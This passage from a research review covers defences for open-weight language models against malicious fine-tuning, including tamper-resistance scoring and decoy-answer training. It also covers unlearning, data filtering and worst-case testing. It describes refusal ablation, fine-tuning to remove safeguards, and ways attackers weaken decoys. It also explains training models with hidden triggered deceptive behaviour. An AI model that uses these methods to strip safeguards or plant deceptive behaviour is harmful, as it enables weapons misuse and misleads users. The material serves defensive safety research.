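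The headline count of 72 includes any increase, and the smallest was 0.022, so the comparison with the undefended controls is stronger evidence. The study ran each attack once and used one set of harmful examples, which covered harm in general rather than CBRNE. It left out TAR, representation noising and AntiDote, but included Booster, which had performed nearly as well as AntiDote in the AntiDote researchers' milder test. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay malicious fine-tuning rather than prevent it.

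### Scoring the whole attack

If defences mainly cause delay, a test that looks only at the start and end of an attack will miss what they achieve. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that covers everything in between. (Their project is separate from the similarly named *TAMPERBENCH*.) At each step t of the attack, they calculate a tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

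Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two means that a model scores well only if it is safe and useful at the same time. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve from the beginning of the attack to its last step, T:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published values lie between 0 and 1, so in effect they are averages over the attack.

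Suppose two models, A and B, have a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack. Each has a safety of 0.75 while its safeguard holds and 0.3 after it fails, so its score drops from 0.45 to 0.18. The safeguard fails at step 400 in model A and at step 50 in model B.

| Invented model | Score before failure | Step at which safeguard fails | Score at step 500 | Average over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
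| A | 0.45 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

A test of the final models would rate them as equal, but the average for A is almost twice as high.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models this way, measuring each every 100 steps during four kinds of attack. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without a special tamper defence, scored highest at 0.358. Among the Llama models with defences, latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and circuit breakers 0.297, while an undefended Llama-3.1 scored 0.316. The 0.005 lead of latent adversarial training over the undefended model is too small to mean much, because changing a single attack setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The undefended model was also a slightly newer Llama, so it was not an exact control.

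TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in the paper's ranking and 0.161 in the paper's text. Its average safety over the attack was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A model that guessed on four-choice questions would get about three-quarters of them wrong, so a safety of 0.917 suggests that TAR often failed to give a usable answer.

It is debatable whether that counts against TAR. Dahlgren and Muhamed treat it as a failure because they want the model to stay useful during the attack. But TAR's designers considered a ruined model to be the attacker's problem, and collapse is the aim of a defence meant to self-destruct. A low TRI can mean that the attacker obtained either a dangerous model or a useless one. Readers need the two curves as well as the combined score to tell which happened. The score also depends on where the researchers stop, since a safeguard that fails at step 600 looks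 perfect in a 500-step test.

### Whether delay counts as protection

Supporters of these defences can accept much of this and still argue that delay is useful. If removing a safeguard takes more time, money or skill, some people will give up or make mistakes. Qi and colleagues accept that a defence could be valuable if it increases the average resources attackers need, even if it does nothing to stop the best attack.

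In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence and slower retraining helps to prevent accidental misuse, from a security regime, where a motivated attacker is trying to defeat it. They designed a defence that slows retraining, but also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including their own, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

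A more modest claim is that these defences prevent accidental damage, and the evidence for it is mixed. Fine-tuning on harmless economics data restored little of the hazardous knowledge that TAR had suppressed, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the effect of representation noising. Qi's group took those 100 examples from earlier research on harmless data that weakens safeguards, so an ordinary user's data might do less damage.

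Against deliberate attacks, a defence's value depends largely on how long it delays the attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues re-tested several older defences under five attack configurations. In one, a model defended with TAR still scored only 31% on hazardous biology after 510 fine-tuning steps. In the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. That is longer than the 23 to 40 steps for representation noising and circuit breakers, but an attacker would choose one of these faster configurations. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

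The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a much more ambitious aim, making the removal of a safeguard take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. *Token Buncher* (2025) estimates that teaching a model with no safety training to follow instructions would take 500 to 2,560 hours on a single graphics chip. That is about 270 to 1,400 times as long as the paper's harmful fine-tuning attacks, which implies that an attack took just under two hours. Doubling or tripling this time would hardly matter to a determined attacker, but multiplying it several hundredfold might. Any further resistance would be wasted if the attacker could start from a version without safety training instead.

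Designers have tried to increase the delay by simulating longer attacks during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but that the gains then diminished. This may be because the attacker's data differ from the designer's, so the real attack drifts further from the simulated one as both get longer. More computing power alone may therefore not close this gap.

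Even a defence that takes many retraining steps to undo is not guaranteed to resist attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two versions of a model can give identical answers but take different numbers of steps to retrain. If an attacker can easily convert the slow version into the fast one, the measured delay disappears. In the paper's experiments, such changes erased or reversed the apparent advantage of a model trained without hazardous biology texts.

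How much a defence helps also depends on which actors it delays and for how long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines the same question for cases when developers withhold a model's weights. A few hours of unfamiliar technical work might stop a novice, but only until someone more capable uploads a copy with the defence removed. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

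Delay also loses value as other models catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts the lag of open-weight models in hacking ability at four to seven months. If weapons-related abilities spread as fast, a defence on one model might delay access by some months, until an equally capable undefended model appeared. Governments and laboratories could use that time to prepare, but only if the defence lasted for months, and the published tests run for far less than that.

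To show that delay protects people, defenders would need to find the easiest attack that works and report how much money, time and skill it takes, as well as how many training steps. The attackers should know how the defence works and keep trying until they succeed or another route becomes easier. Comparison with an undefended model would show how much effort the defence adds, and using testers with different levels of skill would show whom it holds back. The test would also have to account for how hard it is to obtain training data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a serious obstacle. If it is, the usual experiments, which give attackers the data, underestimate how much protection a defence provides.

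## The view that a stripped model should give unreliable answers

The defences discussed so far try to stop an attacker from getting dangerous help, but the re-tests suggest that many only delay the attacker. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusal. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) also considers this probably possible for all open-weight models. The defence in *Fool's Gold* therefore trains the model to give decoy answers once it no longer refuses.

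### Why an unreliable source loses its value

The argument does not require every answer to be wrong. A person who follows a faulty procedure for making a weapon wastes time and materials. If a large share of a model's answers are faulty and the person cannot tell which, they take that risk with every answer they follow.

Unreliable answers are a greater obstacle when each one takes more effort to test. Suppose that a share q of the answers is wrong, that trying one out takes effort C, and that the only way to find out whether an answer is right is to try it. If each answer is an independent draw, a person needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, for a total effort of C/(1 − q). An undefended model that is wrong 20% of the time would require 1.25 attempts, and a defended model that is wrong 90% of the time would require ten, so the defence multiplies the effort by eight. That would hardly trouble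 someone who wanted computer code, which they can run in seconds, but it might defeat someone who needed weeks of laboratory work for each attempt. Russinovich limits the argument to hazards where acting on an answer is expensive.

The errors also have to be hard to spot. If wrong answers looked different from correct ones, the attacker could discard them and ask again with almost no effort. Ideally, a failed attempt should also reveal little. A novice whose procedure fails may not know which part was wrong, or whether they carried it out badly.

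Attackers have easier ways to check answers than testing each one in a laboratory. They can ask the same question many times and look for agreement, or show the answers to someone who knows the subject. Russinovich found that repeated sampling recovers some correct procedures, and many more from some models than from others. The defence therefore makes a correct procedure harder to obtain, and how much harder depends on what the attacker knows and can check.

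### Deception in computer security

Defenders of computer systems have planted false information since at least the 1980s. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an early case at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. An intruder broke into the laboratory's computers in August 1986, and the staff let him continue while they traced him. His connections were too short for telephone technicians to trace him further than a German city. The staff therefore left fake memos where he would find them, about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a secretary invented for the files, asking for classified information.

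Later terms for the practice include "honeypot", a system that is useful to its owner because intruders attack it, and "honeyfile", a bait document that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) distinguishes ordinary security measures, which respond to what attackers do, from deception, which manipulates what they believe. A defender can hide the truth and show something false, draw attention away from the truth, or confuse the attacker by presenting the truth beside plausible falsehoods. *Fool's Gold* mostly relies on confusion, since a stripped model still gives some correct answers among the decoys.

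Honeywords have a more exact theory. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) considered a thief who steals a file of scrambled passwords and unscrambles them. They proposed storing each user's real password among k − 1 false ones. A separate, well-protected server holds the only record of which entry is real, and it raises an alarm if anyone tries to log in with a false one. A method for generating the false passwords is "ε-flat" if a thief's guess has at most an ε chance of being the real password. The lowest possible ε is 1/k, because a thief can always guess at random. With the recommended k of 20 and the lowest possible ε, a thief who guesses has a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

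Decoy answers need something like flatness, because an attacker must not be able to pick out the correct ones. But the password scheme can set off an alarm when an attacker tries a decoy, and a downloaded model can't, since its weights send nothing back to the developer. Juels and Rivest could argue that even a 25% chance of catching each guess would often be enough, because one alarm reveals that someone has stolen the whole file. A decoy answer spoils only the attempt that relies on it, so decoys have to be common to achieve much. A login system can also lock an account after a few failures, whereas someone who holds a model's weights can keep asking.

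Honey encryption is a closer parallel because it works without an alarm. Juels and Ristenpart's *Honey Encryption* describes a way to encrypt messages so that many of the wrong keys produce a believable but false message instead of gibberish. A thief who tries every likely password gets many plausible messages and can't tell which is real. The parallel is still imperfect, because the real message appears only when the thief uses the right key, while a stripped model can give both a correct answer and a false one to the same request.

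These precedents support the reasoning behind decoys more than their practicality. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that major authentication platforms have not adopted honeywords despite more than a decade of research. They attribute this partly to unsolved problems with flatness, reliability and integration with existing systems.

Russinovich draws two requirements from this history. The attacker must be unable to tell true from false with the number of observations they have, and the deception must still work once they know about it. Almeshekah and Spafford similarly distinguish naive deception, which becomes useless once the attacker recognises it, from deception that looks like normal behaviour even to someone who has met it before. Decoy answers could meet the second requirement, because learning that a model contains them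 does not reveal which answers are false. It might even make people distrust the correct ones. Almeshekah and Spafford mention a related tactic in which defenders made real systems look like honeypots to scare attackers away.

They also advise against making deception the primary defence. That is hard with an open-weight model, which may have no other safeguard once someone has removed its refusal. A developer could still combine decoys with earlier measures. Russinovich suggests filtering the pre-training data or adding a defence that makes refusal harder to remove.

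### How this differs from other uses of falsehood

Several other defences for language models use deception, but some run as separate software around the model, for example to trap users caught attempting a jailbreak. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that software, so Russinovich puts the deception in the weights.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also changes the weights, but uses "decoy" in another sense. The defence is meant to preserve refusal by causing attackers who search for the refusal direction to find a false one. Ablating this decoy leaves refusal working. However, according to Russinovich, attacks succeed 65% of the time when the attacker takes the defence into account and estimates the direction again.

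One defence is to teach the model false facts about dangerous subjects so that it no longer knows the true ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*, but the training failed to suppress the model's real knowledge and often increased it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had more success with less hazardous material. They trained models on invented documents written as if a false claim were true, and the models often, though not always, came to treat the claim as a genuine belief.

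The defence in *Fool's Gold* is not meant to change what the model knows, which avoids the difficulties of unlearning. After the defence training, models scored about as well as before on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry, and most of the noticeable changes were increases. However, the correct information is still in the weights, so the defence depends on the attacker being unable to separate it from the decoys.

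### The assumed attacker

Because the defence is meant for first releases, Russinovich assumes that the developer keeps the undefended original private. Comparing the defended and undefended models, each in its clean and attacked states, gives four conditions.

| Model | Clean state | Attacked state |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuses hazardous requests | Answers them as well as it can |
| Defended | Refuses them and otherwise behaves like the original | Answers them fluently, but often wrongly |

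The attacker has full access to the defended model's weights and knows how the defence works. They can look for the refusal direction in the defended model itself instead of using one found elsewhere, try different versions of the attack, and generate as many answers as they like. However, they have no independent source of the correct information.

The task is possible only because the attacker is assumed not to have the right answer already, since a decoy can't fool someone who does. The defence succeeds if the defended model makes more serious errors than the original when both are attacked, but behaves almost identically to it without an attack. Each attack had to remove refusal and expose the model's abilities before anyone looked at how the defence had performed, because a clumsy attack could otherwise have made the defence look good.

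### Training the model to behave differently after an attack

The two earlier defences against refusal ablation, ReFAT and ART, simulate the attack during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Fool's Gold* also simulates the attack, but teaches the model to answer with a decoy. Its training has two stages, and the first uses decoys prepared in advance.

Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the request x. Let A(θ) be the same model during a simulated refusal ablation, and θ₀ the weights of the original model. The first stage lowers the sum of three losses:

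L_seed = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 · L_KL

L_decoy = −E[log π_A(θ)(decoy | hazardous request)]

L_refuse = −E[log π_θ(refusal | hazardous request)]

L_KL = E[KL(π_θ(· | harmless request) ‖ π_θ₀(· | harmless request))]

Here E is an average over the training examples. L_decoy falls as decoys become more likely, but the trainer calculates it only with the simulated attack in place, so the unmodified model is not rewarded for producing them. L_refuse is calculated on the unmodified model and falls as that model becomes more likely to repeat the original's refusals. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the defended and original models would respond to a harmless request in the same way, and it grows as their responses differ more. The factor of 2 gives this term extra weight.

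All three losses act on the same weights, so training can satisfy them together only if the model's behaviour depends on whether the refusal direction is present. As in ReFAT, the trainer recalculates that direction at regular intervals.

The idea has a precedent in models that researchers trained to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and then to misbehave. Russinovich notes that such hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. In *Fool's Gold* the trigger is the state of the model after an attack, and the hidden behaviour is meant to protect people. Russinovich acknowledges that someone with worse intentions could use the same method to plant misleading behaviour.

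The first stage makes decoys fairly common, but the attacked model still gives many usable answers because it has learned enough about the subject to compose correct answers that differ from anything in the training set. The second stage targets these usable answers. The trainer attacks the current version of the model, draws 16 answers to each training request, and has another language model judge them. The trainer then pairs fatally flawed answers with usable answers to the same request and trains the model to prefer the flawed ones.

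This uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training models on comparisons. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · (log r(y_w) − log r(y_l)))]

where r(y) is the probability of an answer under the model in training divided by its probability under a fixed reference copy, both in the simulated attacked state. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is to the difference. The loss falls when the flawed answer gains probability relative to the usable one. The two restrictions on the clean model stay in force throughout.

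After each round, the trainer collects the usable answers that remain and repeats the process, for up to eight rounds. Training ends sooner if improvement stalls, too few usable answers remain, or the clean model starts refusing too many harmless requests. The whole process took about 30 hours for one model with 31 billion parameters.

The second stage, preference training, can also undermine the deception by reinforcing telltale wording in some flawed answers, which could help attackers recognise decoys. This happened in early experiments, even though the prepared decoys had passed a check for such signs. Russinovich therefore excluded flawed answers with telltale wording from the preferred examples, which kept such wording to at most 1.7% of sampled answers.

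### Why the training needs both stages

Preference training is the stronger of the two stages. Russinovich tested whether it works without the first by applying DPO directly to an original model, with the prepared decoys as the preferred answers. After an attack, only 4.7% of the resulting model's answers had a fatal flaw, compared with about 3% for the undefended model. The plan was to stop the experiment if the rate was below 20%. The model had learned almost none of the intended behaviour, though it had not broken down or become evasive.

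A likely reason is that DPO rewards a relative change. The loss can fall a long way if the usable answer in a pair becomes less likely, even if the model still almost never writes the decoy. The first stage raises the probability of decoys directly. Once the model produces some by itself, the second stage can build on them.

The first stage is not enough either. Models that had completed only this stage gave fatally flawed answers about 20% to 40% of the time after an attack. An attacker who combined 64 answers to the same request could still reconstruct a procedure with every checked detail correct for 83% to 92% of the requests tested, a rate no lower than with an undefended model. After four rounds of preference training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave fatally flawed answers in all four samples for 54 of 74 requests not used in training. Without an attack, the trained model still refused every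 hazardous request in the test, and its score on school mathematics problems had not changed.

The evidence against skipping the first stage comes from a direct experiment. The case for the second stage rests more on comparing models before and after it, and on what happened when attackers combined answers.

### The harmless-marker experiment

The theory behind the training is that a behaviour learned under a simulated attack will appear after a real one and not otherwise. This is hard to test with hazardous answers, because a judge must decide whether each one is wrong. Russinovich therefore ran a separate experiment in which the learned behaviour was to begin an answer with a fixed, harmless marker, which can be checked for without a judge.

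The experiment compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B to produce the marker, one with refusal ablation simulated during training and one with the model in its ordinary state. Everything else was the same, including the loss that preserves refusal and the penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless requests. Russinovich repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds and tested each resulting model on 101 held-out prompts. The test used a separately derived attack, not the simulation from training. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the model began its answer with the marker.

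| Seed | Simulated-attack training, clean | Simulated-attack training, attacked | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 99.99 | 78.87 | 0.28 |
| Second | 1.64 | 100.00 | 76.41 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.00 | 99.94 | 79.64 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.55 | 99.98 | 78.31 | 0.14 |

The attack had opposite effects after the two kinds of training. After simulated-attack training, the real attack raised the marker's probability by 99.4 percentage points, from 0.55% to 99.98%. After ordinary training, it lowered the probability by 78.2 points, from 78.31% to 0.14%, a difference of 177.6 points between the two changes. The results were consistent across seeds, although almost all of the 0.55% probability before the attack came from one seed.

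The comparison with ordinary training rules out a simpler explanation, that any behaviour taught to a model becomes more prominent once the model stops refusing. If that were so, the marker should also have become more common when the attack was applied after ordinary training, but the attack nearly eliminated it. Ordinary training may have tied the marker to the same internal signals that ablation removes, although the experiment did not test this.

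An earlier version of the experiment tested the two restrictions on the clean model. When the researchers simulated the attack without either restriction, the model produced the marker in its clean state on all 64 training prompts tested. With either restriction in place, it produced the marker on none of them. Simulating the attack therefore does not keep a behaviour dormant by itself. The restrictions are not enough by themselves either, because the model given ordinary training in the later experiment had both and still favoured the marker in its clean state.

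This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but only for a simple behaviour in one model. The marker is always the same and is unrelated to what the model knows, whereas a decoy has to suit the request and competes with a correct answer the model can give. Russinovich accepts that the experiment does not show that the same cause operates in hazardous answers or in other model families.

The evidence about hazardous answers comes from the main tests. Seven of eight models met the pass marks, and 51% to 90% of their answers after an attack had fatal flaws. These tests compare a defended model with an undefended one, so they can show that the defence as a whole changes the answers, but not how much of the change depends on simulating the attack. Unlike the marker experiment, they include no comparison with ordinary training.

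### Limits set by design

Russinovich confirmed that the defence does nothing against jailbreak prompts by testing a set of them on the defended Qwen3-14B without changing its weights. The model refused only 1.7% of the prompts, and 18.6% of its answers had a fatal flaw, about the same as the 20.0% for the original model. Making decoys appear in this situation would mean changing how the released model behaves, and ordinary users might then receive decoys too. The model's other safety training still has to prevent jailbreaks.

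Decoys also cover only requests that the original model refused. Russinovich trained each model on the hazardous requests it had refused every time, which were between 73% and 99% of those collected, depending on the model. If the released model already answers a dangerous question, the training does not teach it to answer wrongly after an attack.

The experiments show what the training does to a model, but it would not protect any of the eight tested models now, because their undefended originals are already public and an attacker can use those instead. Russinovich has not released any of the defended versions, so no one has observed how real attackers would respond.

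A release would also affect people who mean no harm. Many people download modified versions of popular models, and some may not know that theirs contains decoys. Russinovich says that a developer would have to warn them that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods. Training a model to mislead can also have side effects. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, found that models trained to mislead users on chosen topics also produced hate speech and other toxic content. Their models were deceptive in normal use, whereas the decoy training restricts the clean model, so the same problem need not arise.

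The defence's most consequential limit is against attackers who have correct information from elsewhere. Three further attacks on Qwen3-14B show why. In the first, Russinovich used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that score well, to make the defended model comply with harmful requests. The reward did not depend on whether the answers were true. More than half of the answers still had fatal flaws, compared with about 7% to 8% when the same attack started from an undefended model. The version of the attack that changed all the weights earned a high reward anyway, because a good decoy looks just like a helpful answer.

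In the second, further training on harmless scientific material reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%. But the answers had become vaguer, not more accurate. They still stated only about 16% of the critical details correctly, compared with about 52% for the undefended model after refusal ablation.

The third attack supplied information about the hazards. Russinovich trained the stripped model on answers from a different model that no longer refused, without checking whether each answer was right. The share of its answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of correct details rose from 16% to 38%. An undefended model given the same training also reached 38%, so the gain seems to have come mainly from the new data. When Russinovich repeated the training with deliberately false versions of those answers, the defended model did not improve, and the undefended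 model became about as unreliable as the defended one.

An attacker therefore does not need to be an expert, or even to know which of the borrowed answers are correct. Access to another capable model that does not refuse can be enough to weaken the defence considerably. Such models are easy to find, but an attacker who has one could often ask it directly. Decoys would give the most protection in a model with dangerous knowledge that no available undefended model has, and that protection would last only until an undefended model with the same knowledge appeared.

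## The view that protection should not rest on trained refusal

Tamper-resistant refusal and decoy answers both leave dangerous knowledge in a model and try to control what an attacker can get out of it. Some researchers would rather remove the knowledge. Others assume that attackers will get past any safeguard, and argue that a developer should decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do with its safeguards removed.

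### Unlearning

Unlearning is fine-tuning intended to make a model lose a chosen body of knowledge. The trainer collects a "forget" set of text about the hazardous subject and a "retain" set of harmless text, then lowers a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model's activations on the forget set become more random or, with circuit breakers, turn away from their original direction. L_retain penalises changes to the activations on harmless text, and λ is the weight on that penalty.

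After this training, a model can score much worse on hazardous questions and almost as well as before on everything else. But the loss only requires the activations to change on text that resembles the forget set, so the change can be as shallow and as easy to reverse as the one made by ordinary safety training.

Even harmless training can bring much of the knowledge back, as Qi's group had found with TAR. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the protection from circuit breakers quickly failed when models were fine-tuned on general encyclopaedia articles.

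### Filtering the pre-training data

If filtering keeps hazardous documents out of the pre-training data, an attacker should have little to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions, so they could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

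The filter had two stages. A program first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A small language model then read the flagged documents and approved those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training set. Even with both stages, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

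To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used the biology part of WMDP, the same benchmark as in the TAR experiments. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breakers, so filtering was not the most effective defence before an attack. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

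The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the post-training defences. They also learned nothing hazardous from the encyclopaedia articles that had defeated the circuit breakers. In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

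That is a stronger claim than the experiments support. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, and they acknowledge that other attacks might get more out of the models. The models were also weak by the standards of the time. Even the unfiltered one reached only about 50% on the original biology benchmark, and none had been trained to act as a chatbot.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well. Someone who connects a filtered model to a search tool could therefore restore some of what the filter removed. The researchers point out that this person could also read the search results directly, so the model might add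 little. This argument is more convincing for a fact in a single abstract than for a problem that requires combining many papers.

Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models often stopped them from answering even when the prompt included the abstract, and made them more resistant to interference with their activations. But no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

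Filtering pre-training data seems to work better for removing scientific knowledge than for preventing general bad behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from the data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this may be because a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, whereas expert knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. If so, filtering can limit what a model knows about weapons but cannot replace training it to refuse.

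The effect also depends on how much the developer removes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about CBRN weapons from the pre-training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline and useful abilities survived, but much of the harmful knowledge remained. Outsiders can rarely judge how strict a commercial filter is. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several developers said they filtered their data for safety, but none had published their methods or measured the effect precisely.

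### Protein models and the price of an attack

Many biological models are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Most are open-weight, and according to the AI Security Institute, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing them.

In a study for the institute, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested that justification. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. They then compared the models on several prediction tasks, using viral and non-viral proteins.

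The filter mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones, so larger models lost more from filtering. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses that the unfiltered models happened to predict especially well.

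Fine-tuning on the excluded data then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 AI chip and cost $47 to $79. The computing needed for recovery rose at least 30-fold as model size rose 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think this computing requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though they trained each model only once and used a single architecture.

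The two studies seem to disagree about whether filtering lasts, but they differ in several ways that could explain it.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Language | Protein |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 8 million to 3 billion |
| Pre-training | 550 billion tokens | About 315 billion tokens |
| Longest fine-tuning attack | 305 million tokens | About 1.3 billion tokens |
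| Attack as a share of pre-training | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Result | Substantial resistance | Almost full recovery |
| Estimated computing cost of an attack | About $50 | Up to $79 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as durable. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with earlier defences, which failed after a few hundred fine-tuning steps at most, so resisting 10,000 steps was a large improvement. Maiwald's group looked at the cost of an attack, and they estimate that 10,000 steps on the *Deep Ignorance* models would need only about $50 of computing. They treat this as enough to restore the missing knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* reported that the models still resisted at that point, so the real cost may be higher, though it would have to be much higher to stop a well-funded attacker.

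The protein attack was also about seven times as long relative to pre-training. Maiwald's group trained the models on the same kind of sequences that the filter had removed, whereas the language models were trained on only a small sample of scientific writing on the missing subject. The kind of knowledge may matter too. Related proteins resemble each other, so a model trained on some members of a family can predict the rest reasonably well, but learning one fact about a pathogen helps much less in predicting another.

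Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes an even faster recovery in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but fine-tuning restored the ability to model such viruses in less than an hour on one chip. Some knowledge was present even without fine-tuning, as signals in the model's activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. The researchers add that these predictions are still too unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily.

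An attacker also needs suitable data and the skill to use it, which the cost estimates leave out. Protein sequences are mostly public, but good training data on how to build a weapon may be much harder to find. Lack of skill is a less dependable barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models, and describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them. Maiwald's group concludes that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Data controls look promising because the protein models needed examples from a viral family to predict it well.

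### Testing the model without its safeguards

Since a model's refusals and its ignorance of dangerous subjects may not last, a developer can estimate how dangerous the model would be after an attacker had made it as harmful as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They objected that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated risk from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of the risk from a modified version.

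The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods. Training the model to comply brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and gave the biology version access to the web.

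Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, because the company had already judged o3 to be below that level. On the four internal biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On average, it performed about as well as o3 on four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

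OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also considers whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest, and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing model came close to it without any special training. The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

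OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not weaken the case for release. A more serious difficulty is that each model released slightly ahead of the others becomes part of the comparison for the next, so a series of small advances could pass this test and still add up to a large one. The High threshold guards against that, but only if the tests can detect when a model crosses it. The result also covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought of.

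OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. In the same study, researchers trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini to comply, and the two then did about equally well in biology. o4-mini had similar general ability but no such halving. The result shows that a developer can cut a good deal of biology data with little effect on what the model can do. It is not evidence against strict filtering, because the halving was far milder than the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

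### How the gap grows with size

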